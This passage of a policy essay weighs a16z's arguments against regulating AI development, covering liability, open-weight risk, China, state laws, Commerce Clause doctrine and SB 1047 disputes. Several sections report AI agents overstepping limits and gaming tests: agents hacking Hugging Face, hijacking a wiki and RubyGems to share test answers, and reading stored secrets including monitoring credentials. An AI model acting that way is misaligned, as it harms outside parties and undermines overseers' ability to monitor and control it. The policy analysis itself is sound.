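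The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 when the threat of a lawsuit is enough and when the state should set rules in advance. Liability works well if the company knows more about the risk than a regulator does, can pay for the harm it causes and is likely to face a suit. AI developers do know more than regulators, which supports a16z's argument. But a company with $50 billion in assets that causes $1 trillion in damage can pay for only 5 per cent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much too little reason to be careful. Hugging Face's decision also shows that even an identifiable victim with a strong grievance may not sue.

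The comparison with drugs and aircraft has other weaknesses. A drug treats a particular condition, so a trial can measure whether it works and what harm it does. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses, and the methods for testing it are much less mature. Approving a new drug also often takes ten years or more, and an AI licensing system that worked at a similar pace would do what a16z fears. The pathogen comparison has a different weakness. Very few people have a good reason to keep Ebola virus, whereas millions have a good reason to use a capable model, so restricting access to models would prevent far more legitimate use.

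Rob Atkinson, ITIF's president, suggested a better comparison on the podcast with Perault, though he meant it as an argument against rules on development. He said a car-safety regulator doesn't tell manufacturers which kind of welding to use, only how strong the joint must be. This is a sensible objection to prescribing methods, but a rule about the strength of a joint still applies to the manufacturer, and before anyone drives the car. American carmakers certify for themselves that they meet such standards. SB 53 is looser, because developers write their own safety plans and the state doesn't set a level of safety that their models must meet.

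### Whether the risks are too speculative

Andreessen's 2023 essay is the most forceful statement of the premise that AI's risks are speculative. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", in a passage quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023). He argued that AI is not alive, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will, a comparison Shin (2023) highlighted in Fortune. He also complained that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when danger is near.

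The point that AI isn't alive is weak. A chess program isn't alive and wants nothing, but it will take an opponent's queen because its programmers built it to choose winning moves. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need desires to do what training had rewarded.

The complaint about testability is stronger. Suppose a law costs ten developers $1 million a year each and aims to prevent a catastrophe that would cause $1 billion in damage, the lowest figure that counts as catastrophic in New York. The law pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by one percentage point, but nobody can measure whether it lowers the chance by one point, a tenth of a point or not at all. If the feared loss is human extinction, almost any probability above zero would justify almost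 any law, and a legislator who accepts that reasoning has no way to decide when a rule costs too much.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether it is zero and research could settle the question. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the doubt. They think the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is also speculative. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation now will remove the uncertainty.

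They also expect AI to change society slowly, as electricity did, because organisations take decades to adapt to a new technology. That would leave time to notice and correct problems. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty, for example by tracking how people use AI and how it fails, and policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb an attack or accident. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, partly because these would create single points of failure.

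This supports a16z's opposition to restricting models, but not its opposition to duties on developers in general. If the main problem is a lack of evidence, a law that makes developers disclose what they find would help settle the question, because they hold much of the missing evidence.

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were stressing how powerful AI might become. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their tests, however, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced, which suggests that AI can't yet do open-ended research. They still think human institutions will set the pace of change. Because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they want resilience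 at the centre of policy and treat alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, as only one of several defences.

Other critics without known investor ties question the whole vocabulary of the debate. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace it to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that this vision still shapes policy. After the Hugging Face breach, Sinha wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that panic about rogue minds misdirects public concern. But an idea's origin in fiction doesn't make it false, and these writers are not simply a16z's allies. Sinha wants to clear away the mythology to write better regulation. Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra's 2026 essay is titled *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, but its subtitle adds that the systems "still pose risks".

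Events in 2026 made some AI risks less speculative. In 2023 no model was known to have broken out of a test and attacked another company. By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all acknowledged that their models had hacked outside systems. Outside researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. OpenAI had not previously disclosed either incident.

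The breach also showed how hard it can be to monitor such models. OpenAI's agents coordinated through an improvised message board and read 956 of the company's stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert, according to Constantin. The tool had worked, but the staff who received its alert misjudged how serious it was, a mistake that better monitoring technology alone would not have fixed.

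None of this makes extinction likely, and the damage was far below what the California and New York laws count as catastrophic. But in his 2024 letter Wiener set aside what he called "Terminator" risks and defended SB 1047 as a response to novel pathogens and to cyberattacks that shut down power grids or banks. A power-grid attack is now much closer to what has already happened. The claim that risks from development are too speculative for any law no longer holds for hacking, though it remains a reasonable objection to costly rules that only an extreme scenario would justify.

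Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the breach fits their view, since better isolation and a faster response to the alerts would probably have prevented it. They may be right, but a developer takes these precautions while building and testing a model, so a law requiring them would regulate development.

### Open-weight models and marginal risk

The case for regulating only use is strongest for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded one, its developer can't watch what they do with it or take it back. Even SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down a model applied only while the model was in their possession. If developers were liable for whatever strangers did with their models, many would stop publishing them.

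Suppose a developer gains $20 million from publishing a model, mainly in reputation and in improvements that others contribute, while startups and researchers gain $500 million from using it. If there is a 3 per cent chance that somebody uses the model in a $1 billion attack, full liability would cost the developer $30 million on average. Because the developer would pay for all of the harm but receive only a small share of the benefit, it would keep the model private to avoid an expected loss of $10 million, and startups and researchers would miss out on the $500 million.

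Having no liability creates the opposite distortion, because the developer would publish the model even if the chance of an attack were 60 per cent and the expected harm $600 million, more than the total benefit of $520 million. A negligence rule avoids both extremes. The developer would have to take reasonable care, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, but would not pay for every later crime. SB 53 is milder still, because its penalties are for failing to publish and follow a safety plan or to meet similar duties, not for what other people do with a model. The open-weight argument is therefore much stronger against broad liability than against SB 53.

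Open-weight models can also help defenders. A company that sells access to its model can block requests that look like hacking, even when a security team makes them. After the Hugging Face breach, such restrictions led analysts to switch to a Chinese model, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*.

Both a16z and the independent researchers would judge releases by their marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that from existing tools, such as search engines and earlier models. If a criminal has a 10 per cent chance of completing an attack without the model and an 11 per cent chance with it, the marginal risk is one percentage point, not 11. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing marginal risk in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The concept is useful because much early alarm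 about AI concerned information that anybody could find online.

But the result depends on the baseline. Suppose the chance of a successful attack starts at 10 per cent, and ten successive models each add one percentage point. Each increase looks acceptable when a model is compared only with the one before it, but together they double the chance to 20 per cent. Regulators can detect the total increase by also comparing the risk with its level on a fixed date.

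Timing is a bigger problem for a16z. Nobody can know how much risk a model adds without testing it, and an open-weight model must be tested before release because the release cannot be undone. A policy based on marginal risk therefore requires testing models during development.

### What a16z's own roadmap would require

a16z has since proposed a national law. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* has nine parts, and the first, on punishing harmful uses, follows Perault's principle closely. It calls on Congress to confirm that existing law applies to cases involving AI, and on enforcement agencies to look for gaps. Courts should still consider whether a defendant took good-faith precautions suited to its industry and size.

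Other parts place duties on companies before any harm occurs. Providers of AI services would have to offer parental controls, tell minors that they are talking to a machine and have a protocol for users who mention suicide. These rules apply to finished products, so they fit Perault's view that the law should regulate applications and not the underlying technology. But they go beyond punishing misuse, because they also govern how companies design their products.

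Developers of base models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, would have to publish a set of "AI model facts":

- who built the model
- when they released it, and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it supports
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or licence

This duty applies to developers however anyone uses the model, so it departs slightly from the principle. Less powerful models would be exempt, much as small developers are exempt from the main duties in SB 53. Unlike SB 53, a16z's list includes nothing about dangerous abilities, safety tests or accidents, and most developers already publish nearly everything on it.

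a16z departs further from this argument in the section on national security, where it suggests that a federal office could test models for their usefulness in biological, chemical or nuclear attacks and for "the ability to evade human control". The second test would measure something close to the danger that the firm's co-founder dismissed as a category error. a16z doesn't propose requiring developers to submit their models for testing, or say what should happen if a model fails.

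In the same section, a16z makes the doubtful claim that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk" of cyberattacks because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. Yet a few sentences earlier, a16z warns that AI could let many more groups attack critical infrastructure. The gains to each side cancel out only if defenders adopt AI as quickly and as well as attackers do, and a hospital running old software may take years to catch up.

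a16z also wants Congress to take the lead in regulating model development, while states police harmful use. The roadmap therefore accepts that some law should govern development, and the remaining disagreement is over how much and who should write it. Its disclosure rules would not have applied to the main model in the Hugging Face breach before the attack, if they take effect only when a developer releases a model. The federal testing office might have caught the problem, but only with access to models that OpenAI was still using internally, and a16z has not proposed to require that.

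## The arguments from competition with China and from conflicting state laws

a16z usually gives two reasons together for leaving AI development to Congress and only harmful uses to the states. One is that rules on developers slow American companies and help China catch up. The other is that startups can't cope with fifty different sets of rules. Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, combined the two arguments two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. America's space policy, he wrote, "was not set by Texas or California". But the arguments can pull in opposite directions. The first counts against any rule that slows developers, including a federal one, while the second is a reason to have a federal rule.

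### Whether safety rules would help China

The China argument has four premises:

1. Safety rules delay American developers.
2. The American lead is small enough for the delay to matter.
3. Chinese developers don't face similar delays.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks the rules reduce.

Andreessen has described how well the China argument works on officials. He said on Joe Rogan's podcast in July 2023 that he could have two very different conversations about AI with the same person in Washington (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). The first was about a government that wanted to damage technology companies, but once he brought up China, the same person would tell him that those companies had to succeed. This gives lobbyists a good reason to mention China early, but it isn't evidence that the argument's premises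 are true.

The argument was common in Congress by May 2025. That month, Representative Gus Bilirakis opened a hearing on AI regulation and warned that America risked ceding its lead to China, which he called "close on our heels", according to the transcript in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). A managing director of General Catalyst testified at the hearing.

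The American lead over China is small. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in October. American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead may be larger. But China is ahead among open-weight models. By Raschka's figures, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, and so about three months behind Kimi.

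Existing laws would do little to reduce a three-month lead, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes a developer wait for anyone's approval. Even if writing and checking a transparency report delayed each release by two weeks, the lead would shrink only once, from 90 days to 76, if work on the next model continued in the meantime. The delays would add up only if a developer had to finish each report before starting its next model, which no American law requires. In that case, the lead would fall to six days after six models.

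A stricter law could reduce the American lead over China by more. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, long enough to use up a three-month lead. But each order would restrict only one developer, and its American competitors could keep working.

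Perault presented DeepSeek as evidence that a patchwork of state laws could drive users to foreign products, and called this risk "our current reality". But no state had a frontier safety law in force when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so such laws can't explain the company's success. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the American ban on exports of advanced chips. If he was right, export controls probably do more to preserve the American lead than exempting developers from publishing safety plans would.

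The argument from competition with China is more convincing for open-weight models. Startups that want a model they can modify already have a reason to choose a Chinese one, and a law that made American companies afraid to publish their weights would strengthen that reason. But this is also a much stronger objection to broad liability than to SB 53, and American companies have a commercial reason to keep their best models closed with or without such a law.

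### China's own rules and the talks with Beijing

China also regulates its developers, in one respect more heavily than the United States does. In practice, a large Chinese developer needs the state's permission to launch a chatbot, which an American one doesn't. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. A technical standard from 2024 tells companies to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it shouldn't answer. DeepSeek caught up with its American competitors while these rules were in force.

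However, the Chinese rules are mainly about political content, and they exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they probably would not have applied to an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Beijing can also relax its rules whenever it decides they are holding its companies back. a16z could therefore fairly say that China imposes fewer duties aimed at catastrophic risk, but Chinese developers are still regulated.

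The fourth premise compares two harms. Andreessen told Rogan that China's leaders see AI as a way to control their population and would sell the same tools to other governments. That danger is serious, but a legislator has to ask how much a particular law would change it. Suppose Chinese dominance would be ten times as bad as the catastrophe a law aims to prevent. The law would be worth having if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by more than ten times as much as it raised the chance of Chinese dominance. A law that delays releases by two weeks probably raises the chance of Chinese dominance very little. But nobody can measure either change, so a legislator can't use this reasoning alone to decide whether a law that causes long delays is worth having.

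Some safety rules may even protect the US lead over China in AI. A foreign government that stole the weights of unreleased models would close the gap at once. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure these weights, and the FRONTIER Act would have a similar requirement.

Officials have also used the national-security argument where it hardly fits. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) joined a lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which covered software for decisions such as mortgage lending and student admissions. A department official said that laws like it "threaten national and economic security", but a bank's duty to check its lending software for bias has very little to do with how fast Chinese developers catch up.

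In autumn 2026 the United States and China began to discuss limits on AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

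None of this binds a Chinese developer, so Congress can't assume China will match an American rule. But it weakens the claim that any restraint would be one-sided. An incident channel also depends on domestic reporting, because the US government can't warn China about an accident that an American company has kept to itself. OpenAI could probably have lawfully stayed silent after the Hugging Face breach.

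### How many state laws there are

The patchwork argument is that conflicting state laws are a problem because most AI products are sold nationally. Perault asks readers to imagine a messaging app that has to work differently in Florida and California, and changes whenever its user crosses a state border. Each extra version adds to fixed costs, which are hardest for startups to cover.

The size of the patchwork depends on whether one counts bills, enacted laws or only safety laws for frontier developers. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and over 1,500 more by March 2026, according to Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, which favours federal control, counts more than 180 AI laws passed in 2025, about 15 per cent of the bills it found. Only three states have passed safety laws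 for frontier developers, and only California's is in force so far, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, but many of the duties in the Illinois law start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| State AI bills introduced in 2025 | More than 1,000 |
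| State AI bills introduced in 2026, by March | More than 1,500 |
| State AI laws passed in 2025 | More than 180 |
| Frontier safety laws passed by December 2026 | 3 |
| Frontier safety laws in force in December 2026 | 1 |

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard that the states are building, which it calls "reverse federalism". The laws differ mainly in strictness. New York has a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, and Illinois requires an annual outside audit. A developer that does both will satisfy most of what all three laws require. Following the strictest rules would fail only if one state required something that another prohibited.

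Startups that build products on other companies' models do face differing state laws. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the startup lobbying group Engine, acknowledges that state laws on frontier models share a template but finds more variety in rules on chatbots, children and high-risk uses. If twenty states had different chatbot laws and a legal review of each cost $20,000, a startup with a budget of $5 million would spend $400,000, or 8 per cent of its budget, compared with 0.4 per cent for a single national law.

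But a16z's division of powers would leave many of those laws in place. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) cite a proposed New York law on chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals as one that states may properly pass. Congress would take over regulating the design, construction and performance of models, where the state frontier laws already agree. The proposal would help more with laws like Colorado's, which placed duties on developers as well as on the companies using their software. A startup selling chatbots would still have to check every state's consumer law.

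### The constitutional argument

a16z also argues that some state AI laws may be unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that a state may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, divide it into three rules: a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, burden interstate commerce excessively, or regulate conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders. They accept that few AI bills discriminate, and Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds that none of the significant state AI laws do.

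Under the *Pike* balancing test, from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a state law that treats all businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that the boxes would show where they came from. The grower already packed them 31 miles away in California and would have had to build a new plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

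The Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in stalls too small to turn around in, and most of the farms affected were in other states. The Court upheld the law five to four, with the dissenting justices pointing to estimated costs of $290 million to $348 million. It also rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it affects what people do elsewhere. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Big Business Loses Dormant Commerce Clause as Tool Against States* concludes that anyone challenging a law that doesn't discriminate is now in "a tough spot".

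The ruling is less clear, and a little better for a16z, than the firm's own account implies. Perault and Ramaswamy write that a majority found the burden insufficient, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion. Amy Coney Barrett, the fifth vote to uphold the law, thought the producers had plausibly shown a substantial burden, but she believed judges can't weigh an economic cost against a moral benefit. The four dissenters also saw a substantial burden, and six justices wanted to keep the Pike test.

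a16z's main reply to *Ross* is that AI developers have fewer ways to comply than pork producers. A farmer could keep separate pigs for California or stop selling there. The developer of a base model may have no customers in New York and still come under the RAISE Act if another company uses the model there. A developer of open-weight models can forbid their use in New York, but it can't easily enforce the ban.

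This difference matters for open-weight models, but less for models that run on a company's own servers, because the company can usually tell where a user is and apply that state's rules. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that a state's regulation of internet speech from elsewhere can be constitutional even if it imposes significant costs outside the state.

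The cost of the frontier laws is also low by the standard of *Ross*. If five developers each spent $1 million a year on compliance, they would spend $5 million in total, less than 2 per cent of the lower estimate for pork. The benefit is much harder to measure, but that may hurt the challenger, who has to show that the burden is clearly excessive relative to the benefit. Ramaswamy and Perault conceded in April 2026 that judges "almost never have the data" to apply the test well. They propose that each state AI law come with an estimate of its costs and benefits, followed by regular reviews.

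The best recent precedent for a16z is a 2025 decision by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales between companies outside the state. A law telling a developer in Texas how to train a model for customers in Ohio might fail for the same reason. SB 53 is less vulnerable because it mainly requires developers to disclose and follow plans they write themselves. Perault and Ramaswamy correctly object that even disclosure rules affect decisions people make in other states, but after *Ross* that effect is unlikely to be enough to invalidate a law.

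No court has ruled on whether any of the three frontier laws violates the dormant Commerce Clause. Congress could make the question irrelevant by passing a law that overrides state laws in this field.

### The moratorium of 2025

Congress came close to blocking the enforcement of state AI laws in 2025. In May, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing them into a budget bill. In February, Perault had discussed a temporary moratorium, an option raised by a House task force, that would give researchers time to study the costs and benefits of regulation. The House bill included no federal safety standard. If it had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, New York and Illinois could not have enforced their own acts, and frontier developers would have had no specific safety duties in their place.

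Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made this objection at the May hearing. She agreed that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers, but said the ban would give Congress "another disincentive" to act. Companies that want relief from state laws have a reason to support a federal law that provides it, and they lose that reason if Congress gives them the relief first. A supporter of the moratorium could reply that state laws are hard to undo once companies have organised around them. That might justify a short pause with a deadline for Congress, but it is a poor argument for ten years without any rule.

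The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. In November, House Republican leaders considered reviving it through the annual defence bill, as Alvarez (2025) recounts in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Members of Congress objected in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), and the defence bill passed without the ban.

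### The executive order and the Colorado case

President Trump then moved against state AI laws himself. His order of 11 December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging them. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. Nine days before the order, Arnold & Porter had sent a legal memo, *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to the American Innovators Network, the coalition that a16z and Y Combinator helped to launch.

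An executive order can't cancel a state law. Ordinarily, Congress has to pass a statute that overrides the state law, or a court has to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. A Harvard Law Review blog essay argues that the order could turn the dormant Commerce Clause, which courts apply case by case, into a "blunt deregulatory instrument".

The first test was in Colorado, where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026 over the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. One of its six constitutional claims was under the Commerce Clause, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, but its complaint did not mention effects on other states, Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The parties soon asked the court to suspend the case because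 legislators might replace the law, Bloomberg Government reported in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

They did replace it, and Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker version on 14 May. The lawsuits may have added pressure, but Polis had wanted major changes long before anyone sued. No judge ruled, so the case didn't settle what other states may do.

In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on another theory, that federal consumer law already overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that the states had kept legislating.

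### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for the kind of minimal national standard the order had favoured. By June it was offering to support federal laws on children's online safety and AI-generated replicas of people in return for preemption of state AI laws (Stan 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*).

The most detailed proposal came from Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that she decided to join him after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes their June draft, which combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year limit on state rules. In July they followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which would address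 Trahan's objection to the moratorium by replacing the state frontier laws with federal duties.

Those duties are stricter than SB 53's. Large developers would need an annual independent audit, and the very largest would also have to give licensed outside experts continuous access to their safety work. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost 30 times the maximum under SB 53.

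The bill would also cover some smaller companies. It would define a large developer as one that, over the past three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A startup that had spent that much and earned $100 million would face the main federal duties, although its revenue would be far too low to trigger the main duties in SB 53. One national standard could therefore be stricter for a16z's most successful startups than the state laws it replaced.

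The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws, and regulate the companies and people who use AI. This is close to a16z's division of powers, but with much more federal regulation.

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. Their September draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Gold (2026) reported that month, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, that the negotiators disagreed over how far to go. Congress had passed neither bill by early December, so the three state frontier laws still stand.

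Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Leading the Future, the super PAC funded partly by a16z's founders, had spent money in those elections to support preemption. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) predicts that the result will leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now but suggests it could bring a federal standard. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules, as they can with the minimum wage.

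A federal floor would guarantee some protection everywhere, but it would not give companies the single standard that a16z wants. Courts or regulators would also have to decide which rules are stricter. If federal law required an annual audit and incident reports within 15 days, a state law with a 72-hour deadline and no audit would be stricter on reporting but weaker on audits. And Trump, who has asked for a minimal standard, would have to sign the bill unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

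## Disputed statements of fact, checked against the record

The two sides have disagreed about facts as well as policy, most fiercely over what SB 1047 required. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told both firms on 1 July that they were misleading startup founders about his bill. Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August that Wiener was misreading it.

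Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to the version history in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). When a16z published an interview attacking the bill on 19 June, the current version was dated 5 June. Wiener defended a heavily revised version dated 20 June, and its main definitions were still in the bill when a16z replied. Amendments announced on 15 August then changed many of the disputed clauses.

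### Prison for failing to foresee misuse

In its June letter, Y Combinator claimed that "AI software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this "categorically false" and a scare tactic.

The claim was based on a real clause. The June text required a senior officer to certify the company's compliance each year under penalty of perjury (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The officer had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.

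A wrong prediction isn't perjury. Wiener replied that perjury requires an intentional lie. a16z conceded that he was "generally correct", but argued that California's standard is willfulness, meaning a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts. That is the general definition of willfulness, but the state's perjury statute also requires the person to state as true something "which he or she knows to be false".

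If an officer tests a model thoroughly and certifies that the risk of a biological attack is low, she commits no crime by being wrong, however many people die. She commits perjury if she certifies that the model doesn't give working instructions for a weapon after her staff have told her that it does, even if nobody ever uses the instructions.

California law gives a16z's argument a little support because it treats an unqualified statement that someone doesn't know to be true like one they know to be false. An officer who swore that a model was harmless without testing it could be guilty of perjury. But the certification required an assessment of risk, so an honest officer could state her doubts.

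Founders made a more careful version of the complaint. Chris Lengerich, who runs the startup Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law (*AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, 2024) that perjury made sense for statements about the past, but asked how he could be sure that a jury in ten years would share his view of a future risk. a16z added that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. That is plausible, and something similar already happens in companies' financial disclosures.

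Y Combinator's claim was false. a16z's statement that the bill would impose "in some cases criminal liability" on developers was literally true in June, because lying on the certificate was a crime, but it was misleading in context. a16z general partner Anjney Midha went on to discuss criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad", although the crime depended on what the officer knew rather than what users did.

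### Proving that a model is safe

Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, also said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. This was false. The standard in the bill's 5 June text was "reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Developers needed to give that assurance only to claim an optional exemption from most of the bill's duties. Without it, a developer could still train the model under the full set of duties, unless an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

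Lovely's *Lies and deception* corrected Midha but overstated the correction by claiming that the bill had "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance. An earlier draft required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model was hazardous. That wording is closer to Midha's description, though it did not require proof. California legislators had replaced it before he spoke.

Critics were right that a developer had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, when there was nothing to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. The Assembly committee agreed that it was confusing and deleted the exemption in June.

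### Whether startups were covered

Wiener wrote that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered" and that startups therefore had nothing to fear. a16z replied that the bill also applied to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. It also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

The June text covered a new model if its training met two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million. It also treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever it cost. In August, legislators added a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning, as Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements* (2024) records.

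The table applies both versions to three developers, using the chip speed and the rent of $2 an hour assumed earlier. The third developer uses 10^21 operations, a plausible amount for adapting a large model to a specialised task.

| Developer | Cost of computation | Text of June and July | Text after August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model with just over 10^26 FLOP | About $140 million | Covered | Covered |
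| Fine-tunes a covered model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | About $42 million | Covered at any cost | Covered, since the cost is above $10 million |
| Fine-tunes a covered model with 10^21 FLOP | About $1,400 | Not covered | Not covered |

The second developer shows that Wiener's "only" was wrong. The bill could have covered a company that spent well under half of $100 million, and that figure would have fallen further if the price of computation kept falling. Elsewhere in the same letter, Wiener mentioned that "massive amounts" of fine-tuning could also trigger obligations, but the short version he repeated left this out.

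The third developer's case shows that a16z was wrong about modifications. The firm relied on the term "covered model derivative", and the bill's text gave it some support. A copy of a covered model counted as a derivative whether it was unchanged, slightly fine-tuned or combined with other software, and the definition set no minimum for cost or computation. Foley & Lardner (2024) listed similar categories in a July summary of the bill.

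The bill placed its duties on "developers", which the June text defined as people who trained a covered model from scratch or fine-tuned one with enough computation to cross a set threshold. Below that threshold, the company that had trained the original model remained responsible. A startup that spent $1,400 adapting another company's covered model would have made a "covered model derivative", but it would have had no duties under the bill.

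The older text of 5 June defined a developer more loosely, as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model. Read alone, that definition could alarm a founder, but the next sentence excluded application developers who used other companies' models, and most duties applied only to non-derivative models.

a16z also made a mistake in counting the models that the bill would cover. In its August letter, it reported that at least three existing models exceeded "this threshold", meaning 3 × 10^25 operations, and predicted that the number would at least triple within a year. Its examples were Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26, and none was known to have crossed it. Wiener had written a month earlier that no publicly released model had. The correct count was therefore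 probably zero.

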